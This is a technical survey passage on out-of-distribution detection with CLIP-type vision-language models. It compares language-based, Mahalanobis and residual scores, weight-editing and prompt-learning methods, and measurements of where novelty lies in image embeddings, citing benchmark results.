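In the zero-shot setting, the user supplies only class names. Maximum concept matching (MCM) works in this setting, but an ordinary residual test doesn't, because the test needs in-distribution images to find the principal space. Sentences containing the class names are a poor substitute for those images, because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space (the modality gap) and sentences don't vary in the same ways as photographs.

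In the few-shot setting, the user has between one and 16 labelled images per class. At 16 per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide 16,000 images, which is plenty for estimating variances in 512 dimensions, but a dataset with ten classes provides only 160, which is too few. The third setting uses all the ID training images.

Papers use the labels "zero-shot" and "training-free" loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) calls several scores zero-shot because they need no trained classifier, even though they need ID images. *SeTAR* (Li, Xiong and colleagues) describes a method as training-free that uses ID images to decide how to edit the model.

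### Distances between image embeddings

Demirel and colleagues compared several scores on CLIP ViT-H/14, a much larger encoder than the ViT-B/16 used in most CLIP experiments. ImageNet-1K was the ID dataset, and the table shows FPR95.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 3.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% | 21.2% | 22.6% |
| fDBD | 9.3% | 22.3% | 29.2% | 40.1% | 25.2% |
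| ORA | 14.1% | 23.0% | 28.0% | 38.3% | 25.9% |
| MCM | 17.8% | 26.0% | 35.1% | 41.1% | 30.0% |
| Cosine to class means | 19.9% | 28.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.2% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 77.7% |

ORA, the paper's own method, defines the boundary between two classes as the set of vectors equally similar to both class sentences. It projects the image embedding onto that boundary and measures the angle at the ID mean between the embedding and its projection. A small angle suggests an OOD image. The older fDBD divides the embedding's distance to the boundary by its distance from the ID mean. A longer residual increases the distance from the ID mean, so fDBD combines language with some of what a residual measures. fDBD did slightly better than ORA here, although Demirel and colleagues argue that dividing by the distance from the ID mean hurts detection.

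Relative Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use the class sentences, had the best average. Its advantage over MCM came from iNaturalist and Textures, while MCM was better on SUN. So CLIP's image embeddings contain information about novelty that MCM misses. But Mahalanobis distance did much worse on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder in the WDiscOOD tests, so a good result on one CLIP encoder may not carry over to another.

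Neighbour distance had a poor FPR95 of 77.7%, although its AUROC was 85.8%, probably because a minority of ID images lie far from their neighbours and raise the threshold. Class information accounts for most of the difference from relative Mahalanobis distance, since using the cosine to the class means, which ignores variances, lowers FPR95 to 32.5%.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found the same weakness on ViT-B/16. They scored each image by its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour among 25,000 ImageNet images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of held-out ImageNet images, 93.7% to 99.3% of the images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures also passed (the FPR95). They take this as evidence that the four test sets are visually close to ImageNet, and they found one igloo photograph in both Places and ImageNet. But closeness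 can't be the whole explanation, because a language-based score on the same encoder had an average FPR95 of 26% on the same four sets. CLIP's training compares images with texts and never with other images, so it doesn't directly make the distance between two images reflect their classes.

Demirel and colleagues' CLIP comparison doesn't include Residual or ViM. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists ViM for ViT-B/16 among the visual methods that need training on ID or extra data. ViM's average FPR95 over the same four OOD sets was 50.2%, compared with 42.2% for neighbour distance and 39.9% for energy. ViM adds a scaled residual to the free energy, so including the residual seems to have made detection worse than using energy alone.

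Residuals' usual advantage on Textures also almost disappeared. ViM's AUROC on Textures was 18 points above energy's on the BiT classifier, but here it was 87.2%, only 0.4 points above energy's.

### Words for what is absent

The strongest language-based methods add words for things outside the class list. NegLabel takes words from WordNet, a large lexical database, that are far in meaning from the ID class names. If an image has similarities s₁, …, s_K to the class sentences and n₁, …, n_L to the negative ones, the score is

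$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{L}e^{n_j/\tau}}.$$

A low score marks an OOD image. CSP extends the word list with further phrases built from WordNet's nouns and adjectives.

Newer methods also learn from the test images. TINS starts with 2,000 negative words and finds test images with low scores. For each one, it learns the embedding of an invented word so that the sentence "a photo of [invented word]" matches the image. A penalty keeps the sentence embedding away from the average embedding of each ID class, which TINS computes from 16 images per class. TINS then scores later test images against the invented words as well.

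The table gives average FPR95 on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, with ImageNet-1K as ID.

| Score | Needs besides class names | Encoder | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | nothing | ViT-B/16 | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | WordNet | ViT-B/16 | 25.4% |
| CSP | WordNet | ViT-B/16 | 17.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | training on ID or extra data | ViT-B/16 | 42.2% |
| ViM | training on ID or extra data | ViT-B/16 | 50.2% |
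| InterNeg | WordNet, ID images, the test stream | ViT-B/16 | 14.0% |
| TINS | WordNet, ID images, the test stream | ViT-B/16 | 6.7% |
| MCM | nothing | ViT-H/14 | 30.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | ID images | ViT-H/14 | 22.6% |

On ViT-B/16, NegLabel's word list lowered FPR95 by 18.5 points compared with MCM. On ViT-H/14, replacing MCM with relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses a set of ID images, lowered it by 7.4 points. The encoders differ, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but the word list seems to help more than the ID images on this benchmark.

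TINS has a large advantage over a residual test, which is fixed in advance, because it has already adapted to unlabelled OOD images from the same test set when it scores later images. Yang and colleagues also chose the settings for TINS on this benchmark. When the four OOD sets arrived one after another, its FPR95 rose to 9.6%, which is still very low.

Near-OOD images remain hard for language-based scores too. On the near-OOD sets from OpenOOD, FPR95 was 79.0% for MCM, 69.5% for NegLabel and 57.9% for TINS. On the far-OOD sets, FPR95 was 13.0% for TINS.

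### Editing CLIP's weights

SeTAR keeps the language-based score but changes the encoders that produce the embeddings. Each layer of CLIP's transformers contains a feed-forward part, which expands the layer's internal vector with a matrix W_up, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original size. SeTAR simplifies W_up by keeping only the r largest terms of its singular value decomposition:

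$$W_{\mathrm{up}}=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \widehat W_{\mathrm{up}}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The terms with small singular values σᵢ, called minor components, disappear. A greedy search chooses how many to remove from each layer:

1. Start at the last layer of the image encoder.
2. Try removing 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of the singular values, and measure a loss on ID images each time.
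3. Keep the share with the lowest loss, and move one layer down.
4. After the first image layer, do the same for the text encoder, again from last to first.

The loss comes from LoCoOp, a prompt-learning method, and rewards correct classification of ID images while penalising matches between class texts and background patches. The search tries eight non-zero shares for each of the 12 layers in each encoder, which takes 192 trials and about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Testing every combination would take 9²⁴ trials.

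Li and colleagues tested SeTAR on ImageNet-1K and on Pascal-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with few object classes. GL-MCM extends MCM with a second softmax score computed from the image patch that best matches any class. The table shows average FPR95 on ViT-B/16.

| ID dataset | Score | Original CLIP | SeTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | MCM | 43.1% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | GL-MCM | 35.3% | 33.1% |
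| ImageNet-1K | NegLabel | 25.4% | 23.1% |
| Pascal-VOC | MCM | 37.2% | 32.5% |
| Pascal-VOC | GL-MCM | 29.4% | 23.9% |

The gains were consistent but modest. For MCM on ImageNet-1K, AUROC rose from 90.7% to 91.1%. On SSB-hard, FPR95 fell from 89.3% to 88.3%, so most near-OOD images were still accepted as in-distribution. Nearly all of the benefit on ImageNet-1K came from editing the image encoder, which alone gave an FPR95 of 40.3%. Classification accuracy stayed about the same.

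Li and colleagues also tested removing random components or those with the largest singular values, instead of the minor ones. On ImageNet-1K, both alternatives gave exactly the same results as the original CLIP, probably because the search found nothing worth removing. On Pascal-VOC, random removal lowered MCM's FPR95 to 33.6%, which was most of SeTAR's gain. With GL-MCM, even removing the largest components lowered FPR95 from 29.4% to 25.4%. The evidence for choosing minor components is therefore much stronger on ImageNet-1K than on Pascal-VOC.

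### Does SeTAR discard what a residual test needs?

SeTAR treats the directions that a weight matrix amplifies least as noise, while a residual test uses the directions along which ID embeddings vary least to detect novelty. The two methods don't necessarily conflict, because they rank directions by different criteria.

A direction can rank low by singular value but high by the variance it contributes to the output. If a matrix multiplies one direction by 0.1 and the inputs have a standard deviation of 20 along it, the output has a standard deviation of 2 from that direction. If the matrix multiplies another direction by 3 but the inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along it, the resulting standard deviation is 0.3.

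SeTAR also edits layers inside the encoders, while the residual tests described so far mostly use vectors from near the encoders' outputs. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so information in a direction that W_up now maps to zero stays in the internal vector, where other parts of the network can still use it.

Even if both methods concerned the same directions, the findings for both could be correct. MCM depends only on similarities to class texts, so small unrelated variations can disturb it. A residual test could use the same variations as evidence of novelty. The SeTAR experiments use only class-based scores such as MCM, GL-MCM and energy. A direct test would compare the AUROC of a residual score before and after SeTAR's edit.

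One SeTAR experiment suggests that the minor components have some use. In a variant called SeTAR+FT, Li and colleagues retrained these components on ID images instead of deleting them. MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet-1K fell from 40.2% to 38.8%, and its AUROC on SSB-hard rose from 64.2% to 68.1%.

### Learning prompts with a null-space projection

*Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025) introduces SubCoOp, which uses a projection to train CLIP's prompts. It builds on CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. SubCoOp learns 16 such vectors, each with 512 coordinates, from up to 16 images per class, and keeps CLIP's encoders fixed.

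SubCoOp first sorts the patches of each training image. A patch counts as relevant if the image's true class is among the 100 classes whose texts best match the patch. SubCoOp uses the other patches, mostly background, in place of OOD images.

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the prompt vectors, and let Π = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ be the projection onto their span. For patch features fᵢ, the two subspace terms are

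$$L_{\mathrm{ID}}=\sum_{\text{relevant } i}\frac{\lVert (I-\Pi)f_i\rVert}{\lVert f_i\rVert},\qquad L_{\mathrm{OOD}}=\sum_{\text{irrelevant } i}\frac{\lVert \Pi f_i\rVert}{\lVert f_i\rVert}.$$

Suppose a patch feature has length 1, with a component of length 0.6 inside the span and one of length 0.8 outside. If the patch is relevant, it adds 0.8 to the first term, and if it is irrelevant, it adds 0.6 to the second. Training therefore moves the span towards relevant patches and away from background. Because the patch features don't change, the first term works rather like PCA on the relevant patches.

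The full loss is

$$L=(1-p)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}+p\,(\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{ID}}+\lambda_2L_{\mathrm{OOD}}+\lambda_3L_{\mathrm{Ent}}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gives the true class. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and L_Ent makes predictions for irrelevant patches as undecided as possible. When the model is unsure of the true class, p is small and the patch terms count for less, because the sorting of patches is then less reliable. The paper gives conflicting values for the three weights λ, which makes the exact results harder to reproduce.

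After training, SubCoOp discards the projection and scores images with GL-MCM, so the subspace terms can help only by producing better prompts. Its results therefore don't test whether OOD images have large null-space components.

The span of the prompt vectors also has no natural meaning among image features before training with the new loss. CLIP's training aligns the outputs of its two encoders, and the patch features are outputs of the image encoder, but the prompt vectors are inputs to the text encoder.

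Sayem and Ibrahim added the subspace terms to four prompt-learning methods to isolate the terms' effect. LoCoOp and SCT are versions of CoOp that already include the entropy term, and OSPCoOp creates extra training examples by painting over parts of the images. The table gives average FPR95 for ImageNet-1K against the usual four OOD sets, with 16 images per class.

| Method | Without subspace terms | With subspace terms |
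|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 30.9% | 28.8% |
| LoCoOp | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| SCT | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| OSPCoOp | 25.5% | 24.7% |

SubCoOp is SCT with both terms. FPR95 fell in every case, by 0.9 to 2.8 points, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.2 points across three training runs. The consistent drop across methods is better evidence than any single improvement, and the improvement for OSPCoOp could easily be due to chance. On four harder tests that split ImageNet classes into ID and OOD groups, SubCoOp's FPR95 was 0.9 to 2.1 points lower than SCT's.

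The ablation tested the two subspace terms separately and together. Adding only the relevant-patch term, which fits the span to familiar content, lowered SCT's 28.2% to 26.9%. Adding only the null-space term for background lowered it to 27.3%, and adding both lowered it to 25.5%. The null-space term therefore helps a little, though less than the relevant-patch term.

SubCoOp, trained on 16,000 ID images, reaches 25.5%, almost the same as the 25.4% that NegLabel reaches with a word list and no ID images.

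Few-shot images can also be used to compute a distance score. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) fits Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model for small samples, to CLIP embeddings. For each class, the image model's uncertainty grows with distance from the reference images in any direction. Unlike a residual, this uncertainty can therefore detect movement along a dominant direction.

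### Where class names work badly

ImageNet suits language-based scores because its classes have distinctive names and its images are ordinary photographs. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven scores on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 17 ID datasets. They computed Mahalanobis distance from unlabelled ID images, using the classes CLIP predicts for them. The table gives FPR95 for some of the datasets and the mean over 16, which excludes one dataset whose OOD images overlap with its ID images.

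| ID dataset | MCM | Largest similarity | NegLabel | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 47% | 96% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 38% | 0% |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97% | 40% | 45% | 0% |
| Painting | 90% | 99% | 50% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| MNIST (digits) | 32% | 24% | 70% | 0% |
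| Mean of 16 | 55.8% | 51.3% | 36.5% | 34.9% |

Mahalanobis distance had the lowest mean, but its perfect scores are weak evidence that it can recognise new content. For EuroSAT and Quickdraw, the OOD images came from a shared pool of photographs, which a detector could distinguish from satellite images or line drawings by image type alone. The pool may also contain some of the ID categories.

CIFAR-100 is more informative because its standard OOD sets include other small photographs. In a separate test with only 1,000 unlabelled ID images, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 37.7% on CIFAR-100, while the best score that used class names had 61.5%.

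The failure on ImageNet-1K probably came from a lack of data. That separate test used 1,000 images, or about one per ImageNet class, which is far too few to estimate variation within classes, and FPR95 was 96.6%. The relative Mahalanobis result on ViT-H/14 suggests that ImageNet itself did not cause the failure.

NegLabel's failures came instead from choosing nearly the same words for every dataset. Each list overlapped the ImageNet list by at least 89.5%. Compared with MCM, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet-1K, but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on MNIST.

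De la Jara and colleagues explain the differences among class-name scores by separating two kinds of evidence. Level is the largest similarity to any class text. Sharpness is the largest similarity minus the average similarity. MCM captures only sharpness, since its softmax ignores any shift shared by all the similarities. They show that when the temperature τ is large compared with the spread of the similarities,

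$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)\approx \frac1K+\frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_i s_i-\frac1K\sum_i s_i\right).$$

With similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 and τ = 1, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.067/3 = 0.356, which agrees with the exact MCM score to three decimal places.

MCM ignores a change in similarity shared by all the classes, even when that change carries most of the evidence, which explains the bird results. A photograph of a bird matches many bird names fairly well, so no class stands out and MCM has little to measure. Photographs of other things match all the bird names badly, so the largest similarity separates them from birds almost perfectly. The ActSub experiments with the softmax-invariant direction also suggested that a shared change can carry evidence.

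To use both kinds of evidence, the team built CEG, a wrapper around existing detectors. It converts the detector's score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among ID images and keeps the lowest, so one unusual value is enough to reject an image. The team tested it on five ID datasets: two versions of ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The averages give equal weight to ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST.

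CEG lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and that of Mahalanobis distance from 40.0% to 21.7%, the best result among nine detectors. The distance between image embeddings therefore seems to provide information that class names lack. However, De la Jara and colleagues developed CEG on smaller versions of the same five tests, so the gain may not be as large on new data.

### From CLIP to SigLIP2 and PE-Core

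The same study compared CLIP with Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's PE-Core, two newer models that also match images to texts, using base-size encoders for all three. It tested five class-name scores on 13 ID datasets, counting the six related DomainNet collections as one. The best score changed with the model on seven of the 13. The table shows the best score and its FPR95 for some of the datasets. "Softmax" here means the largest softmax probability at the temperature set in training, which is much lower than MCM's.

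| ID dataset | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | GL-MCM, 53.4% | MCM, 52.1% | GL-MCM, 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest similarity, 14.5% | Largest similarity, 8.0% | MCM, 8.8% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | Softmax, 32.6% | Largest similarity, 10.9% | Largest similarity, 12.4% |
| DTD (textures) | Largest similarity, 64.5% | GL-MCM, 54.0% | Largest similarity, 35.0% |
| EuroSAT | Energy, 16.8% | Energy, 9.3% | Energy, 4.2% |

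When a different score was best on the newer model, the score that was best on CLIP had an FPR95 between 0.6 and 20 points higher. The gap was largest on Caltech-101 with PE-Core, where FPR95 was 32.5% for the softmax score and 12.4% for the largest similarity. The same score's FPR95 can also differ sharply between models. On MNIST, MCM's FPR95 was 31.5% with CLIP, 88.9% with SigLIP2 and 37.5% with PE-Core.

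De la Jara and colleagues conclude that rankings don't transfer, but the largest similarity had the lowest mean FPR95 on all three models, at 41.3% for CLIP, 31.1% for SigLIP2 and 27.1% for PE-Core. MCM's mean was at least 6.9 points higher on each. A user with no OOD examples could reasonably start with the largest similarity, though it did worse than MCM on ImageNet-1K with all three models.

The three-model comparison leaves out Mahalanobis distance because the team hadn't kept the necessary image features for all the models. It therefore gives no evidence on whether residual-type scores keep their ranking when another model replaces CLIP.

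### Larger encoders

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) argue that as models grow, their embeddings make OOD images easier to separate and the choice of detector matters less. They compared two detectors that use ID embeddings without class labels. One measures the Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings to estimate how the density of ID data changes around a new point.

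The main image experiments used DINOv3, a family of encoders trained on images alone. The table shows average AUROC with ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) as the in-distribution dataset and SSB-hard and NINCO as the out-of-distribution datasets.

| DINOv3 encoder | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7% | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Base | 79.7% | 83.4% | 3.7 points |
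| Large | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.5 points |

Replacing the small encoder with the large one raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 18 points, about twice the largest gap between the two detectors. The higher-scoring detector also changed at the base size, so neither was consistently better. On some tests, the two performed equally well. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, both scored 86.4% with the small encoder and about 97% with the large one.

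These near-OOD results are encouraging for methods based on image embeddings, because residual scores had performed badly on SSB-hard and NINCO with ImageNet classifiers. But Mahalanobis distance uses both the principal space and the residual, so the results don't show which of the two produced the improvement. Barkley and colleagues did not test a residual score alone or a CLIP-type model.

The CLIP results fit their argument less well. In the SeTAR experiments on ImageNet-1K, moving from the base-size CLIP to the large one lowered MCM's FPR95 from 43.1% to 37.2% but raised GL-MCM's from 35.3% to 40.7%, so MCM was worse than GL-MCM with the base model and better with the large one. On Pascal-VOC, the larger model did worse with both scores, and MCM's FPR95 rose from 37.2% to 52.2%. On embeddings from the even larger ViT-H/14, relative Mahalanobis distance and neighbour distance differed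 by 55 points in FPR95 and by nearly nine in AUROC.

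## Measurements of where novelty appears in vision-language embeddings

Benchmark results for CLIP-type models don't settle whether novelty lies mostly in the principal space or in the residual. Some studies examine the embeddings more directly by measuring how much each direction contributes, separating the part of an image embedding that relates to text from the part that doesn't, or comparing layers. Most of these studies were not designed to test residual scores, so applying their results to those scores requires some inference.

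### Which directions separate OOD images

*Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared Mahalanobis distances on about 20 image encoders, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset. The encoders included ordinary ViTs, three CLIP models, and BEiTv2 and EVA02, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. The CLIP models had all been fine-tuned as ImageNet classifiers, so they no longer use a text encoder and may behave differently from the original CLIP.

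The team split the class-wise distance into one term for each eigenvector of the within-class covariance matrix. The separation along eigenvector uᵢ, with variance λᵢ, is

$$S_i=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\!\left[\frac{(u_i^{\top}(z-\mu_k))^2}{\lambda_i}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\!\left[\frac{(u_i^{\top}(z-\mu_k))^2}{\lambda_i}\right],$$

where μ_k is the class mean from which the distance runs. A positive value means that OOD images lie further out along that direction than ID images do. The team then recomputed FPR95 while adding directions one by one, starting from either the highest or the lowest variance.

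The number of directions that gave the best result varied a lot between networks, from few to almost all. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K had its lowest FPR95 with only the lower-variance half of the directions.

Dropping the dominant directions can improve detection even if they only add noise. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each adding 1 on average to an ID image's squared distance, with a variance of 2. If an OOD image's novelty adds 80 to the squared distance, all of it in the 384 lower-variance directions, the increase is 2.9 standard deviations of the squared distance computed from those directions alone, but only 2.0 standard deviations of the squared distance computed from all 768.

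A large average separation did not guarantee good detection either. BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had larger separations than the version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but its FPR95 with relative Mahalanobis distance was worse, at 39.1% against 33.1%. FPR95 depends heavily on the spread of the scores, which an average does not measure.

Janiak and colleagues report that, for CLIP, OOD images lie far from the ID data as a whole, whichever class they resemble, so the distance to the overall mean worked consistently well. This supports tests that don't use class labels. But the distance combines T² with a weighted residual, so the result isn't evidence for one over the other.

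They also compared the eigenvalues of the ID and OOD covariance matrices, using the relative change

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\lambda_i^{\mathrm{OOD}}-\lambda_i^{\mathrm{ID}}}{\lambda_i^{\mathrm{ID}}}.$$

They plot these changes for CLIP but do not say whether the large or the small eigenvalues change more. Knowing this still wouldn't determine which score to use, because the two covariance matrices can have different eigenvectors. For example, the flat cloud from the first section has variances of 4 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. An OOD cloud with these variances swapped has the same eigenvalues, so every Δᵢ is zero, yet most OOD points have large residuals. Covariance matrices also don't capture any shift of the mean.

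The results for different detectors are more informative. The table shows FPR95 averaged over NINCO, SSB-hard, OpenImage-O, Textures and iNaturalist.

| Encoder | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP base, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 55.2% | 65.3% | 41.7% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| CLIP base, fine-tuned on 12K classes, then 1K | 49.0% | 51.9% | 30.0% | 33.5% | 27.8% |
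| CLIP large, fine-tuned on 12K classes, then 1K | 45.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| ViT trained on ImageNet-21K | 51.1% | 37.3% | 34.0% | 53.2% | 57.7% |

ViM combines a scaled residual with the energy, which usually behaves much like the largest logit. On the three CLIP encoders, ViM's FPR95 was 16 to 24 points below that of the largest logit, so the residual probably helped a good deal. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, the difference was 25 to 33 points. But with the original CLIP, ViM had done worse than energy alone. Fine-tuning may have changed where novelty appears, or the original class scores may have been better.

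Mahalanobis++ still beat ViM on all three CLIP encoders, though only by 0.9 points on the large one. On the ViT, ViM did far better than Mahalanobis distance, which fits the finding that the dominant directions hurt detection there. But most of that advantage came from the logits, since the largest logit alone reached 37.3%.

All these measurements are averages over a test set, and the next novel input may move in a different direction. Suppose 90 of 100 OOD images move ten standard deviations along a low-variance direction, and the other ten move three standard deviations along a dominant one. The average squared separations are about 90 and 0.9, so on average a residual test looks better. But that test would miss all ten images that moved along the dominant direction, and a different source of OOD images might produce only images like those.

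Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to predict from ID images alone how well Mahalanobis distance will work on a given encoder. Their best predictor multiplies the local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data fill around a typical point, by the rate at which the within-class variances fall from one direction to the next. Its rank correlation with Mahalanobis performance was 0.85, which is probably optimistic because they picked this product after trying many measures on the same encoders.

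### Text prototypes and the modality gap

The modality gap makes it harder to use class sentences as reference points for images. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* that sentence embeddings are poor substitutes for visual prototypes, the vectors that would best classify images if labelled images were available.

Their argument has two steps. First, they show that the best visual prototype w for a class is a weighted sum of image embeddings, scaled to length one. Images of the class have positive weights, and other images have negative ones. The prototype therefore lies in the span of the image embeddings. Second, let r be the class's sentence embedding and P_S the projection onto that span. Only the projected part of r can contribute to the dot product with w, so

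$$\lVert r-w\rVert^2 = 2-2\,r^{\top}w \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\lVert P_S r\rVert\right).$$

If r has a part of length 0.6 outside the span, the part inside has length 0.8, and the squared distance to the best prototype is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that better-worded sentences alone can't remove the gap.

The mathematics does not fully support this conclusion, so the case for visual prototypes has to rest on experiments. Embeddings from CLIP's base-size model have 512 dimensions, so 512 images with linearly independent embeddings already span the whole space. The part of r outside the span is then zero, and so is the bound. If r does have a part outside the span, that part is perpendicular to every image embedding and adds nothing to any similarity. It only shortens the useful part of r, which is equivalent to changing the temperature if the shortening is equal for all classes.

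Hu and colleagues learn the prototypes from unlabelled test images as they arrive:

1. Start with the class sentences as ID prototypes and NegLabel's negative words as OOD prototypes.
2. Score the new image with NegLabel. Treat it as ID if the score is at least β and as OOD if it is at most 1 − β. Otherwise, skip the next step.
3. Move the ID or OOD prototypes, depending on that decision, towards agreement with CLIP's own soft predictions for the image. Scale them to length one again.
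4. Score the image with NegLabel's formula, using the current prototypes.

On ImageNet-1K with CLIP ViT-B/16, the method averaged 12.8% FPR95 and 97.8% AUROC. AdaNeg, an earlier method that also learns from test images but keeps text embeddings as anchors, had an FPR95 of 18.9%. AdaNeg thus achieved about half of the improvement over NegLabel's 25.4% without replacing the text prototypes. TINS, which keeps its prototypes as sentences, did better still.

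The team also proves that the prototypes' average excess loss shrinks towards zero as more images arrive. But the loss measures agreement with CLIP's predictions, not the true labels. If CLIP confidently classifies an OOD image as an ID class, the update moves the ID prototypes towards that image.

A PCA residual uses no texts, so the modality gap doesn't affect it, but the gap can hide novelty in a text-span residual. Suppose every image embedding has the same component of length 0.8 outside the text span, and a novel object adds 0.1 in a perpendicular direction, also outside the span. The residual's length rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. If the mean image embedding is subtracted first, the length rises from 0 to 0.1, which is much easier to detect.

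### Components that images and texts share

If image embeddings contain parts that never appear in text embeddings, those parts are natural places to apply a residual test. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried to identify them in six models: two versions each of CLIP and OpenCLIP, plus SigLIP and SigLIP2.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. The dictionaries in these measurements had eight times as many atoms as the embedding had dimensions, and each embedding used about 20 atoms. The dictionaries were trained on a million embeddings from LAION, a collection of web images with captions.

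Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same data about equally well, so the researchers added the assumption that a concept shared by images and texts should have the same average squared strength in both. They therefore added a small term to the loss that favors using the same atoms for an image and its caption. In a test on synthetic data with known shared concepts, an ordinary autoencoder matched the true pattern of use with an accuracy of 0.29, and the autoencoder with the extra term reached 0.52. When the assumption was false, both reached about 0.82, so the extra term doesn't seem to produce false shared concepts.

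In the real models, most atoms responded to both images and texts and had moderate strength. A few very strong atoms responded to only one of the two, and they accounted for most of the modality gap. Removing all the one-sided atoms made image and text embeddings overlap. This lowered the retrieval score by at most 0.021 on five of the six models. On the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, the score fell by 0.125, so shared and one-sided content were less cleanly separated there.

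A strong atom that is nearly constant across images has little effect on a residual test that subtracts the image mean. Without the subtraction, the first principal component will largely follow the constant part. Mixing text into the reference data is worse. If half of the reference embeddings are text and the image and text means lie 0.8 apart, the gap alone contributes a variance of 0.16 along one direction. The total variance of unit-length vectors can't exceed 1, so the gap would probably become a dominant direction even though it doesn't reflect how ID images vary.

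The image-only atoms often captured features such as bad cropping, while the shared atoms captured objects, colours and actions. This suggests that covariate shift appears largely in the image-only part and semantic shift in the shared part, where comparison with class texts can also detect it. If so, a residual dominated by image-only content would respond more readily to a new camera than to a new object. Dhimoïla and colleagues did not test this on OOD images.

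Their dictionaries also left 12% to 26% of the variance unexplained. An autoencoder trained to reproduce as much variance as possible tends to reproduce low-variance directions poorly, and those are the directions a residual test uses. Both kinds of atom could therefore fail to represent novelty in those directions.

### Inside and outside the text span

Apart from normalisation, CLIP's class scores depend only on the image embedding's projection onto the span of the text embeddings. Two studies from 2026 measured how much class information this projection keeps and how much lies in the span's complement. Both measured classification accuracy on known classes, not OOD detection.

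In *DEFTS*, Zeng (2026) tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on 12 datasets by projecting the image embeddings onto the text span and assigning each image to the nearest class mean. This was much more accurate than matching images to the class sentences. The span therefore contains enough information to tell the classes apart, but the sentence embeddings are not at the best positions within it. This is better evidence of misaligned text prototypes than the bound from Hu and colleagues, because it concerns a part of the embedding that affects the scores.

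The text span also did consistently better than a random subspace or a PCA subspace with the same number of dimensions. On some datasets, such as Food101, it even did better than the full embedding. So the directions in which ID images vary most don't always distinguish their classes. Lighting, background and composition can dominate the variance, so some of the class information ends up in the residual. This is mildly encouraging for PCA residuals, although information that separates known classes may not help detect a new one.

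The span of the class texts was almost equally useful no matter how well Zeng worded them, but detectors that add texts for the unknown are very sensitive to wording. A different template may move the class texts without changing their span much.

ImageNet was an exception in these experiments because its 1,000 class sentences span all 768 dimensions of the model, which leaves no complement. On most other datasets, removing even 5% of the variance among the texts lowered accuracy when Zeng estimated the class means from all the training images. With only a few images per class, the same reduction raised accuracy, because fewer dimensions meant less noise.

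In *Project and Mix*, Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026) also measured the complement of the text subspace. They used CLIP ViT-B/16, defined the text subspace by the text directions that explain 99% of the variance, and classified images by the nearest class mean in each part. On Stanford Cars and UCF101, a human-action dataset, the text subspace was more accurate than the full embedding, and the complement performed poorly. On a dataset of Lego bricks, the full embedding and the complement were both more accurate than the text subspace.

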